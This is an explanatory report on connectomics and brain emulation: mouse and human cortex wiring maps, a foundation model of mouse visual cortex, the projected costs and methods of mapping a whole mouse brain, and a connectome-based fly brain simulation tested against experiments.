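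Ding and colleagues then separated what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Similarity in either one predicted which axons ran near which dendrites, but only similarity in what the neurons responded to predicted which pairs formed synapses. The neurons receiving signals from one cell also resembled each other more than a preference for similar partners alone would produce. An artificial network of 1,000 units, trained to classify images, developed both patterns. Its accuracy fell further when the team removed connections between similar units than when they removed equally strong connections at random. This suggests that connections between similar neurons help process images, though it doesn't show that the brain learns the way the network did.

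Such a rule probably could not replace much of a map. Synapses between similar neurons were larger, but the correlation was only 0.032, so similarity accounts for about 0.1 per cent of the variation in size. An effect this small is easy to detect with thousands of pairs, but it barely helps to predict the size of any particular synapse. The data also come from a single mouse.

Different types of inhibitory neuron connect to different targets, according to *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex* (Schneider-Mizell, Bodor and colleagues, 2024). One type, PV, places its synapses on and around the cell bodies of its targets. Another, VIP, mainly inhibits other inhibitory neurons, which can release excitatory neurons from inhibition. Modellers often treat inhibition as covering everything nearby. When *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro-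 and mesocircuitry (Part II)* instead added these preferences to a simulated piece of cortex, inhibition of the excitatory neurons became sparser and moved closer to their cell bodies. A separate analysis of the wiring, *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome* (Reimann, Egas Santander and colleagues, 2024), found that excitation flows forward through large, non-randomly arranged groups of neurons.

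### A model trained on mouse recordings

The mouse recordings also helped to produce an unusually accurate model of visual cortex. Developers train a foundation model on a large and varied body of data, then adapt it to new tasks with little extra training. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to mice. The model takes in a video and the animal's eye position, pupil size and running speed, and predicts each recorded neuron's response from moment to moment.

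It has four parts. The first uses the direction of the mouse's eye to calculate what the mouse could see, and the second represents its behavioural state. Both feed a large shared core, an artificial neural network that extracts visual features over time. A small readout for each neuron combines the core's features at one location in the visual field. The team trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. For each new mouse, they left the core unchanged and trained only the other three parts.

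They scored the model with a normalised correlation,

CC_norm = r / r_max

where r is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, and r_max is an estimate of the highest correlation a perfect model could reach given the noise in the recordings. With less than 30 minutes of training video from a new mouse, the typical neuron scored above 0.65. Models trained from scratch on one mouse needed over an hour. For the MICrONS mouse, the median score ranged from 0.58 to 0.76, depending on the scan. Squaring these figures suggests that the model captures roughly a third to three-fifths of the variation that anyone could predict.

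The model also worked on images unlike its training videos, including flashing dots and drifting stripes. The team estimated each neuron's preferred orientation from the model's responses to moving noise patterns, then compared it with the orientation measured in the living mouse. Among the 11 per cent of neurons with the strongest preference, the median difference was 4 degrees.

The model contains no wiring data. Wang, Fahey and colleagues linked it to the map afterwards, using the 512 weights that each neuron's readout assigns to the core's features. They call these weights a "functional barcode". From the barcode alone, a simple classifier identified a neuron's visual area 68 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. It identified which of 11 anatomical cell types a neuron belonged to 32 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent by chance. Recording quality and cell type both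 vary with depth, so recording quality could explain some of the cell-type result, but the barcodes still improved the predictions when the classifier also used each neuron's depth. Ding and colleagues used the same barcodes to compare the features that neurons prefer.

The team calls this a step towards a "digital twin" of the mouse's visual system. Under the 2008 definitions, it is a simulation rather than an emulation, because its core is a general-purpose network that doesn't copy the mouse's circuits. It also covers only excitatory neurons in a mouse passively watching a screen. Its success shows that a model can predict well without a connectome, and it sets a demanding benchmark for any future model built from the wiring.

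One difficulty is that recordings of this kind may not determine such a model's parameters. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that many different parameter settings can fit the same passive recordings, so researchers also need to switch neurons on and off and see what changes. MICrONS recorded responses to videos, not to the stimulation of chosen neurons.

### A piece of human cortex

Human tissue usually becomes available only through surgery. In *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues mapped a sample from the left temporal lobe of a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. Her surgeons had removed it to reach diseased tissue in the underlying hippocampus. The sample spans all six layers of the cortex, about 3 millimetres, but is only 170 micrometres thick. Jeff Lichtman's laboratory at Harvard cut it into 5,019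 slices, and Jain reports that imaging them took 326 days. Google's team then segmented the 1.4 petabytes of images.

The sample contains 57,180 cells, including 16,087 neurons and 32,315 glia. The software detected about 150 million synapses. The volume is slightly larger than the mouse block but holds far fewer neurons, because neurons are much less densely packed in human cortex. Shapson-Coe and colleagues put the density at about 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, nearly ten times lower than in comparable mouse cortex and about a third lower than earlier estimates for this part of the human brain.

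The most striking result is that a few connections are unusually strong, with many synapses between an axon and a single cell. When an axon contacts a cell, it forms just one synapse in 96.5 per cent of cases, and four or more in only 0.092 per cent. Yet 39 per cent of the neurons with many mapped inputs received at least one connection of seven or more synapses. The team proofread one axon from a pyramidal cell, the most common kind of excitatory neuron, and found 53 synapses on a single inhibitory neuron nearby. The axon formed clusters of synapses at eight places on this neuron, whereas most of its other contacts looked incidental, with a synapse or two where it happened to cross a dendrite. The automatic tracing probably missed other strong connections because it broke some axons into pieces. Nobody knows what strong connections do, and without recordings from this tissue, researchers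 can't check whether the strongly connected cells respond alike, as Ding and colleagues could in the mouse.

The sample looked normal under a light microscope, but the team can't rule out subtle effects of long-term epilepsy or its treatment. The map is also much rougher than FlyWire. In a test on 104 neurons, proofreaders needed an average of about 760 corrections per cell, not counting errors on the tiny spines on the dendrites. The software missed 35 per cent of the inhibitory synapses in a checked set of axons, compared with 11 per cent of the excitatory ones. A model that used the raw map would therefore start with too little inhibition.

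### What fragments of cortex leave out

| | Larval zebrafish | Mouse (MICrONS) | Human (Shapson-Coe and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | whole brain | visual cortex | temporal cortex |
| Volume | 0.08 mm³ | 0.93 mm³ | 1.05 mm³ |
| Share of the brain's volume | all | about 0.2% | about 0.0001% |
| Activity recorded in the same tissue | possible in principle for most neurons | yes, excitatory neurons | no |
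| Proofreading | under way | 1,433 axons | a small number of neurons |

The mouse figure assumes a brain of about 500 cubic millimetres. The human figure comes from Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped in Spectacular Detail*, which puts the sample at one-millionth of a brain. The human share is smaller when measured by number of neurons, at about one in five million.

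Besides being small, a cubic millimetre of cortex is cut off from the rest of the brain. Signals from the eye reach the visual cortex through the thalamus, and other inputs come from distant parts of the cortex. The axons that carry these signals enter the block from the side or from below as stumps without a cell body, so nobody can tell which neuron they belong to or what it was doing. Outgoing axons are also cut at the edge. One excitatory axon in the MICrONS block runs for 18.9 millimetres, counting all its branches, inside a block barely over a millimetre wide, and the map can't show where any branches that left the block went. Anyone who simulates such a fragment as a working circuit has to make up most of the signals that would come from outside.

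Larger samples of cortex would recover more of the connections between cortical areas, as MICrONS did by placing its block where areas meet. They still wouldn't contain the hypothalamus, the brainstem or the dopamine neurons of the midbrain, which lie beneath the cortex and help to produce hunger, fear and the signals that mark whether something went better than expected. For anyone who hopes to learn about human motives from wiring, the absence of these structures is more serious than the missing connections between cortical areas. The two best maps of mammalian tissue show a good deal about how cortex processes what an animal sees, but almost nothing about how the brain produces what the animal wants.

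### Towards a whole mouse brain

The obvious remedy is to map an entire mouse brain, which Health Tech World's *Google and Harvard researchers map fragment of human brain* describes as the ultimate goal of the collaboration behind the human sample. The US National Institutes of Health supports this work through its BRAIN Initiative, whose BRAIN CONNECTS programme funds methods for mapping whole mammalian brains. In 2024, Jain said the next target was the mouse hippocampus, to be mapped with partners at Harvard, Princeton and elsewhere.

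*On human nanoscale synaptome* calculates that 500 cubic millimetres, imaged with as much data per cubic millimetre as MICrONS, would fill about one exabyte, or a thousand petabytes. The same five microscopes would need about 250 years to image this volume. Faster microscopes can shorten the imaging, but Zanichelli and colleagues regard proofreading as an important bottleneck too, because mammalian neurons are large and have complicated shapes.

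A complete mouse connectome still appears to be some way off. In May 2026, the Allen Institute's list of the field's advances in wiring maps still used a portion of the visual cortex as its mouse example. Mapping the hippocampus would be a useful intermediate step, since it is much larger than the MICrONS block and central to memory. But it would not supply the missing circuits for hunger, fear and reward. Capturing those would require a map of either the whole brain or the hypothalamus and brainstem.

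## What it costs to map a brain, and how fast the cost is falling

The price will largely determine whether anyone maps a whole mouse brain. Published estimates run from $30 million to more than $20 billion, depending mostly on how much work people would still have to do by hand.

### The four main costs

The money goes mainly on imaging, segmentation, proofreading and storage. All except proofreading grow with the number of voxels, the tiny blocks of tissue that serve as three-dimensional pixels. If V is the volume of the tissue and v is the volume of one voxel, the scan contains N = V / v voxels. The costs are then roughly:

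- imaging time = N / (r × m), where r is the number of voxels a microscope captures per second, averaged over the whole project, and m is the number of microscopes;
- segmentation cost = N × c, where c is the computing cost per voxel;
- proofreading cost = n × h × w, where n is the number of neurons, h the hours of work on each and w the cost of an hour;
- storage cost = N × b × p / k, where b is the number of bytes per voxel, p the price of keeping a byte for as long as the project needs it, and k the compression ratio.

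According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers usually want voxels 10 to 20 nanometres wide to see synapses properly. At 10 nanometres, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels. At 25 nanometres, it would contain about a sixteenth as many, which would make everything except proofreading much cheaper. But the thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres wide, so software would lose track of them more often and people would have more mistakes to correct.

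At two bytes per voxel, the 10-nanometre scan would fill about one exabyte, which agrees with the earlier estimate based on MICrONS and with the one in *The mind of a mouse* (Abbott et al., 2020). Keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, according to *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne's 2024 post for the non-profit E11 Bio. Compression could avoid most of this cost. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a method that compresses electron microscope images by up to 128 times without harming the later tracing, which would reduce an exabyte to about 8 petabytes. Payne suggests compressing the data as they arrive. Throwing away detail is a risk, though, because later software may be able to use it. FlyWire, for example, began with another group's old images.

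### From $16,500 a neuron to $100

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. Both figures are in 2025 dollars and cover everything from preparing the tissue to proofreading. They are unaudited best estimates for the main worm, fly and zebrafish projects, supplemented by experts' opinions of current costs.

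A rough check supports the lower figure. Schons writes that the main zebrafish project, which recorded a larva's brain activity and then imaged the same brain, has cost more than $10 million since 2019. For 78,000 to 100,000 neurons, that is at least $100 to $130 per neuron. The total includes the recordings and hundreds of failed attempts, so the wiring map alone must have cost less. But proofreading was still going on when Schons wrote, so the final cost was unknown.

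The cost of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 to $100 over about 39 years, halving roughly every five years. At $100 a neuron, mapping the mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion. Mapping them for $1 billion, which Zanichelli and colleagues treat as an affordable budget, would require about $14 a neuron. (Schons rounds this to $10.) If the cost kept halving at the historical rate, it would reach $14 around 2040. A chart in Zanichelli and colleagues' summary sheet projects a much faster fall, towards $1 a neuron by 2030. Reaching $1 from $100 in 2025 would require the cost to halve about every nine months, so the projection assumes that new methods will reduce the cost much faster than past ones did.

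The neuron is also a poor unit for comparing animals, because a worm neuron has about 20 synapses, a fly neuron about 360 and a mouse neuron several thousand. The worm map cost about $800 per synapse, and a fly map at $100 per neuron costs about 28 cents per synapse. A $1 billion mouse map would have to cost less than half a cent per synapse. Compared with the fly map, the cost must therefore fall sevenfold per neuron or about sixtyfold per synapse. Volume gives a third, less certain answer because published figures for the fly brain's size vary widely. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the mouse brain at about 28,600 times the volume of the fly's, while Payne puts it at about 6,500 times.

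### Wellcome's estimate for a mouse

The most widely cited estimate for mapping a mouse brain comes from a 2023 report by Wellcome, a British charity that funds medical research. According to Schons's summary of the report, imaging would cost $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years and producing 500 petabytes of data. Human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion. The whole project, which nobody has carried out, could take up to 17 years. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* rounds these figures to about 15 years and $10 billion.

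The imaging part is consistent with what microscopes can do. Twenty microscopes running for five years provide 100 microscope-years. At one byte per voxel, 500 petabytes is 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels, so each microscope would have to average about 160 million voxels a second, which is within the range Zanichelli and colleagues give for the best current microscopes. The budget works out at $2–3 million per microscope-year.

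Payne adds a figure for aligning the images and segmenting them, at $400 million a year for two years. The total would then be about $8–22 billion, or roughly $115 to $315 a neuron. Payne says that proofreading accounts for more than 95 per cent of the cost, but on these numbers that is true only at the upper end. At the lower end it is about 87 per cent. (Payne also gives proofreading as $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, which comes to $14–30 billion and doesn't match the $7–21 billion total in the same post.)

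Wellcome estimates in the summary of its report *Scaling up connectomics* that manually proofreading a map of a mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years. Proofreading FlyWire's map of a fly brain took 33. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, so the estimate implies that each mouse neuron would take about six times as long to proofread. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is just under three hours per neuron.

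Three hours per neuron may be too low an estimate. Proofreaders of the human cortex sample reportedly spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 245 million hours, or 122,500 person-years, which is close to Wellcome's figure. But the human sample was a thin slab, so most of each long axon lay outside it and didn't have to be traced, whereas in a whole brain people or software must follow each axon to its end. Schons says a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron, and puts the cost of proofreading a rodent neuron at about $1,000. At that price, proofreading alone would cost $70 billion for a whole mouse brain.

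Proofreading is a much smaller share of the budget for a small brain. If each of FlyWire's 33 person-years of proofreading had cost $70,000, the lowest rate Wellcome's figures imply, the total would have been about $17 per neuron. The falling cost of mapping worms, flies and fish is therefore weak evidence of how soon proofreading a mouse brain will become affordable.

### Multi-beam microscopes and X-rays

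An ordinary scanning electron microscope moves one beam across a slice of tissue. A multi-beam microscope splits the beam into many smaller ones that scan separate patches at the same time, and software stitches the images together. Zeiss had built a version with 61 beams by 2015, and current machines have 91.

A 91-beam microscope can capture up to 3.6 billion voxels a second. At that speed, it could image a mouse brain in less than four and a half years. But microscopes stop for maintenance and sample changes, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the realistic average at 100 to 200 million voxels a second. At that rate, a mouse brain would take 80 to 160 microscope-years. That is still much faster than MICrONS, whose five single-beam microscopes would have needed about 1,250 microscope-years for a whole brain.

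Wellcome estimates that a five-year project would need 20 machines, while Zanichelli and colleagues suggest 40 to 50, which implies a lower average speed per machine. The Allen Institute has assigned two 91-beam microscopes to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain over five years, which will provide a practical test of these estimates.

Preparing the tissue would still be a problem even with faster microscopes. For a mouse connectome, laboratories would have to stain nearly a cubic centimetre of brain uniformly and cut it without losing any slices, and Abbott and colleagues list both tasks among the obstacles. Laboratories can reliably process pieces about a millimetre thick, so they would first have to cut the brain into slabs and later rejoin the axons across every cut.

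X-rays pass through much thicker tissue than electrons do, so a laboratory could image a large block without slicing it as finely. The microscope records the block from many angles, and software reconstructs its interior. In 2020, Kuan and colleagues imaged blocks of about 0.06 cubic millimetres at a resolution finer than 100 nanometres, which is still too coarse to resolve synapses reliably. In 2023, Bosch and colleagues got below 40 nanometres and could see individual synapses, using very cold samples and radiation-resistant resins. Other researchers have imaged a whole mouse brain with X-rays, but only well enough to see cells. Nobody has yet imaged a volume that large at a resolution that shows synapses. The work also depends on synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays, and Zanichelli and colleagues list a full synchrotron or X-ray centre among projects costing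 $100 million or more.

### Expansion microscopy

Light microscopes are cheaper than electron microscopes, but they blur together objects less than about 200 to 250 nanometres apart. Expansion microscopy overcomes this limit by enlarging the tissue. A laboratory preserves the brain, soaks it in chemicals that form a gel throughout the tissue and attach to its molecules, and then adds water. The gel swells like the absorbent material in a nappy, pulling the molecules apart while keeping their arrangement. Repeating this with a second gel expands the tissue further. Synapses that were too small for a light microscope then become large enough to see.

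The most relevant version for wiring maps is LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics), which Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025. They expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold in each direction, for an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. They stained the tissue to show the outlines of all its cells and imaged it with a light microscope. preLights' *Light microscopy based dense connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, a summary of the work, describes how people first traced some neurons by hand to show that it was possible. The team then used those tracings to train flood-filling networks, which start from a point inside a cell and spread outwards until they reach its edge. After several rounds of prediction and correction, the software reconstructed axons and dendrites accurately and attached nearly all dendritic spines in the right place.

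LICONN imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres of tissue, measured before expansion, in 6.5 hours. A mouse brain contains 500,000 such volumes, so one microscope would need 3.25 million hours, or about 370 years. Finishing in five years would take about 74 microscopes, compared with Wellcome's 20 electron microscopes. The method also expands tissue 16-fold in each direction, which increases its volume about 4,000 times, so the expanded brain would fill about two litres.

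The ExA-SPIM light microscope, developed at the Allen Institute, captures 946 million voxels a second, about 56 times LICONN's rate, and costs $175,000 to $250,000. It can image an entire mouse brain, expanded threefold, in 24 hours per colour, but its voxels cover far more tissue than LICONN's. After a fourfold expansion it resolves 250 nanometres across and 750 in depth, which is enough to follow a few labelled axons but far too coarse to trace every neuron. If LICONN samples could be imaged at ExA-SPIM's voxel rate, a mouse brain would need only about seven microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues describe that kind of combination as a goal, and a new lens under development would resolve only 50 to 150 nanometres.

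For emulation, the greatest advantage of this method may be that it can show specific molecules. A laboratory can wash expanded tissue with antibodies that stick to particular receptors or other proteins and glow under the microscope. Kang and colleagues mapped more than 20 proteins in one mouse sample this way in 2024. Such a map could supply some of the information about synapses that electron microscopy misses. But a microscope can distinguish only a few colours at a time, so each extra round of staining means imaging the tissue again, which adds to the 370 microscope-years needed for the outlines alone.

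### Protein barcodes

E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its method, PRISM, gives each neuron a recognisable combination of proteins. The non-profit Convergent Research launched E11 Bio as a focused research organisation, which is a temporary non-profit set up like a start-up to solve one technical problem.

A laboratory injects a living mouse with viruses carrying genes for 18 protein tags. The viruses infect neurons at random, so one cell might make tags 2, 5 and 11 while its neighbour makes 3, 5 and 16. The proteins spread through each cell, including its axon. After the mouse dies, the laboratory expands the tissue about fivefold and stains it in several rounds to identify the tags at each point. Software then uses the fragments' tags as well as their shapes to decide which fragments belong to the same cell. If an axon disappears in a damaged slice and a fragment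 with the same tags appears on the other side, the software can join them without following the axon through the gap.

With 18 tags, each either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible combinations. If a mouse's 70 million neurons were spread evenly across them, each combination would belong to about 270 cells, and in practice some combinations would be far more common than others. A barcode therefore narrows down the possible cells, but the software still needs position and shape to identify the right one. Payne expects later versions to have millions or billions of combinations. The method also requires infecting neurons in a living animal, so it can't help map a brain donated after death.

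The published test covered about 10 million cubic micrometres (0.01 cubic millimetres) of mouse hippocampus. Zanichelli and colleagues report that barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than a single colour did, and that they worked across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. This is good evidence that the idea works, but barcodes alone would not cut proofreading enough. Even an eightfold saving on Wellcome's figure would leave 12,500 person-years of proofreading.

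In December 2024, Payne announced that E11 Bio aimed to increase both the volume and the number of barcodes about tenfold each year and to map a whole mouse brain within five years. These targets are at least consistent, since five tenfold increases from 0.01 cubic millimetres would give 1,000 cubic millimetres, twice the volume of a mouse brain. The schedule would require samples of roughly 0.1 cubic millimetres in 2026 and 1 cubic millimetre in 2027. The later steps look much harder because the viruses must reach nearly every neuron in whole slabs of brain.

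### Automatic proofreading

Others are trying to make software better at correcting its own mistakes in ordinary electron microscope images. The most promising tool is PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in May 2025. It uses a neural network that learned how real neurons branch and curve from thousands of examples that people had checked. The network scores whether joining two fragments would produce a plausible neuron, and the system rejects joins that score badly. This prevents many errors that people used to have to catch.

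According to Schons, PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading about 80-fold, and proofreading with it covers about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of human work, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years, and cost roughly $260–780 million at the rates Wellcome's figures imply. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise say the newest methods cut proofreading costs to about the level of imaging costs. If the result holds for a whole brain, it would remove most of the $7–21 billion in Wellcome's estimate. But it comes from small pieces of tissue, and the software has many more chances to make a mistake on an axon that runs the length of the brain.

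The last part of the work can be hard to automate, as results from the fly show. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the decisions people made while proofreading the map of the male fly. They calculate that the model could have delivered 90 per cent of the benefit of one kind of proofreading, in which software directs people to likely errors, at 80 per cent less cost. They also used it to attach 200,000 loose fragments to neurons automatically, which would have taken a person four years. Yet this raised the share of the fly's connections with both ends identified by only 1.3 percentage points. Most of the remaining fragments are small, and each adds very little to the map.

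Researchers are also testing general-purpose AI models on proofreading. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) tests whether large language models can deal with the wrongly split and wrongly merged neurons that proofreaders look for. A newer set of tests, *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (2026), compares specialist networks with models that handle both images and text. In one task, a model is given three views of a spot in a fly's brain, with one segment coloured red, and has to decide whether that segment is a single neuron. The examples come from places that experts corrected and similar places that they left alone.

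A high score on such decisions would not be enough to replace people. If each neuron needed as many corrections as those in the human cortex sample, a model that got 99 per cent of them right would still leave seven or eight mistakes per neuron. A single bad merge can attach a large part of another neuron to the one being traced.

### The $30 million mouse brain

The lowest recent estimate comes from an essay published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. According to the essay, faster light microscopes, expansion, barcodes and better segmentation could bring the cost of a mouse connectome nearer to $30 million "in the near future". The head of E11 Bio and a co-founder of Convergent Research wrote the essay, so both are linked to the organisation developing the method. They know the technology well, but they stand to gain if funders believe the figure. They ask Congress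 for $150 million to map five mammal brains.

| Estimate for one mouse brain | Total | Per neuron | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, with Payne's segmentation cost | $8–22 billion | $115–315 | people do the proofreading |
| Zebrafish price applied to the mouse | $7 billion | $100 | a mouse neuron costs no more than a fish neuron |
| Zanichelli and colleagues' affordability threshold | $1 billion | $14 | a budget, not a forecast |
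| Schons | $100 million or more | $1.40 or more | software does nearly all the proofreading |
| IFP | $30 million | $0.43 | new methods work together at full scale |

The budget in the essay doesn't support $30 million for a first brain, because it includes about $50 million for microscopes, robots and storage that the project would need before it finished any map. The figure makes sense as an average ($150 million divided by five), but the essay also says that the second and third brains would be cheaper still. Payne forecast a hundredfold reduction, which would bring Wellcome's estimate to roughly $80–220 million. Payne gives figures of tens of millions, or perhaps $10 million, only for later brains, once somebody has paid for the equipment and development. Schons likewise puts a first mouse in the "low hundreds of millions" and later ones in the tens of millions, although the same essay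 elsewhere gives $100 million.

Measured results are further from the essay's price of $30 million for a whole mouse brain. At PATHFINDER's speed, spending all of that on proofreading would pay proofreaders about $4 an hour and leave nothing for microscopes. If a third of the money went on proofreading at $35 an hour, the work would have to go about 26 times faster than it does with PATHFINDER. The largest barcoded sample that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is one 50,000th of a mouse brain. Harvard's project to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, or 2 per cent of a mouse brain, had a budget of $33 million. At that rate a whole mouse brain would cost about $1.65 billion, though much of Harvard's budget was for developing methods, which would not have to be paid for again.

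The $30 million estimate could still prove right. The cost of reading a genome fell by far more than this once machines replaced manual work, and AI may soon do proofreading well. But the estimate depends on several methods improving at once and working together in whole brains, while the published tests cover hundredths of a cubic millimetre or less. For a first mouse brain, a few hundred million dollars is easier to defend, and even that assumes that software takes over almost all the proofreading. Tens of millions is a reasonable hope for the brains that follow. Comparing individuals would take many maps, so the cost of these later maps may matter more for emulation than the cost of the first.

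## Computer models of brain activity built from wiring data

A wiring map leaves out some numbers that a brain model needs, such as the strength of a synapse. Of the two best-known models of the fly brain, one gives every neuron the same standard values and adjusts a single number, while the other trains 734 numbers until the circuit can perform a visual task.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

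Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built the simpler model from FlyWire's map. It contains 127,400 neurons, about 91 per cent of FlyWire's final count, so it counts as a "whole brain" under only one of the two thresholds in the 2025 report on brain emulation. An earlier model, described in *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, had 20,089 neurons, and software predicted their connections from images of individual cells.

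Shiu and colleagues used a leaky integrate-and-fire model, in which a neuron sums its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. Two equations describe neuron i:

dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

Here v_i is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g_i is the combined effect of recent inputs. This effect fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage responds more slowly, with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to −52 millivolts and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

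When another neuron j fires, the model waits 1.8 milliseconds and then adds a weight to g_i:

w_ji = (synapses from j to i) × (+1 or −1) × W

The sign comes from FlyWire's transmitter predictions, and the team counted dopamine and serotonin as excitatory. W is the effect of one synapse and is the same for every synapse in the brain.

W is also the model's only free parameter. The team set it to 0.275 millivolts because, at that value, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a particular feeding motor neuron fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. They took the other parameters' values from earlier experiments and models.

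### One neuron reaching threshold

Suppose a resting neuron has three inputs. A is excitatory and makes 100 synapses on it, B is excitatory and makes 80, and C is inhibitory and makes 40. The neuron fires if its voltage rises by 7 millivolts.

One spike from A adds 100 × 0.275 = 27.5 millivolts to g. The voltage rises by much less than that, because the push fades before the neuron can catch up with it. If g₀ is the initial push, solving the two equations gives

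rise after t milliseconds = (g₀ / 3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

This reaches its peak after about 9 milliseconds, at 16 per cent of g₀.

| Spikes arriving together | Initial push (mV) | Highest voltage (mV) | Does the neuron fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27.5 | −47.7 | no |
| A and B | 49.5 | −45, after about 5 ms | yes |
| A, B and C | 38.5 | −45.9 | no |

With these values, a resting neuron fires if it receives input from the equivalent of 162 excitatory synapses at once. Neuron A could also make it fire without input from other neurons by spiking twice, 10 milliseconds apart, because the second input would arrive before the effect of the first had worn off.

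If C fires alone, the voltage dips and recovers, and no other neuron is affected. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibition matters only when it opposes excitation. Real neurons often fire without a stimulus, and this difference explains some of the model's mistakes.

### Tests on feeding

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the feeding tube on its head. The circuit behind this response is convenient for testing the model because FlyWire's map includes all of its taste and motor neurons. Shiu and colleagues stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model and measured the response of MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. Stimulation at 10 spikes a second activated 45 neurons in the whole brain, rising to 455 at 200 spikes a second. Stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons on one side excited the MN9 on the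 opposite side more strongly, which is consistent with how a fly curves its proboscis towards food.

The team then looked for the neurons linking the sugar-sensing neurons to MN9. In the model, they stimulated each of the 200 most responsive neurons separately, and also silenced each one while the sugar-sensing neurons were active. They found 47 neurons that responded to sugar and could activate MN9 by themselves, and the response to sugar also depended on 14 of those. Earlier experiments on living flies had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger the movement. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight activated MN9. Flies need five of the ten types for a normal response to sugar, but silencing neurons in the model identified only three of those five.

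One prediction contradicted biologists' suggestion that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which responds to low concentrations of salt, helps attract flies to salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, but unlike bitter-sensing neurons, they could not cancel a strong sugar signal. The team tested this in flies genetically modified so that light would switch on one group or the other. Activating either group reduced the response to a weak sugar solution, but only activating the bitter-sensing neurons abolished the response to a strong one. The match between prediction and experiment is better evidence for the model than its agreement with already known circuits, since nobody could have chosen the model's settings to produce this prediction.

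The team's model also predicted that six particular neurons were necessary for a fly to extend its proboscis to water, and silencing five of them in living flies reduced the response. Of five neurons that the model marked as unnecessary, four proved to be unnecessary.

### Where 91 and 95 per cent come from

Overall, 91 per cent of 164 predictions from this model agreed with experiments on flies, according to the paper. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, an account of a later project that joined the model to a simulated body, says the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy", but the paper contains no such result.

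Most of those predictions came from one screen. The team had fly lines that let them switch on specific cell types in the brain's feeding region with light, and they found 106 of these types in FlyWire. For each type, they tested whether stimulating it made MN9 fire in the model and whether it made the real fly lift its proboscis.

| | Fly responded | Fly did not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a response | 10 | 1 |
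| Model predicted no response | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, which is probably the source of the circulated figure. Shiu and colleagues write only that accuracy was above 90 per cent.

The percentage looks less impressive given the base rate. Only 14 of the 106 types produced a response in living flies, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent. The model's positive predictions are more informative. Ten of the 11 were correct, and they included ten of the 14 types that move the proboscis. Shiu and colleagues acknowledge the problem by separately reporting accuracy without the screen, which was 84 per cent on the other 58 predictions, or about 49 correct.

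Almost all the predictions were about whether a neuron would respond, or whether switching it on or off would change one simple reflex. The model does not predict how a fly walks, chooses between foods or behaves over time. The team warns that even the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate and recommends comparing conditions instead, such as more and less bitterness.

### Grooming, and the model's mistakes

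The second set of tests used a separate circuit, in which touch-sensitive neurons in a fly's antennae respond to a disturbance by triggering grooming through a short chain of cells. Shiu and colleagues stimulated 147 of these sensory neurons in the model and identified the main cells in the known chain, including the two types of descending neuron that start grooming.

They also found a case where counting synapses would have given the wrong answer. Two groups of sensory neurons connect to aBN1, a cell in the chain, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. Based on those counts, both groups should excite aBN1, but only the first did so strongly, both in the model and in recordings from living flies. The second group also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit aBN1. When the team silenced these three in the model, the second group could activate aBN1 too. This inhibition may explain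 the difference, but nobody had tested that in flies when the paper appeared.

The model's failures also suggest what it is missing. A cell type called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis, but not the model's simulated flies. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and the team suspects that it works by quieting another inhibitory cell, which can't happen in the model because that cell is already silent. A second type, Usnea, matters for the response to sugar in flies but not in the model. When the team disrupted an enzyme that Usnea would need to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. Usnea therefore probably relies on these chemical signals, which the model leaves out.

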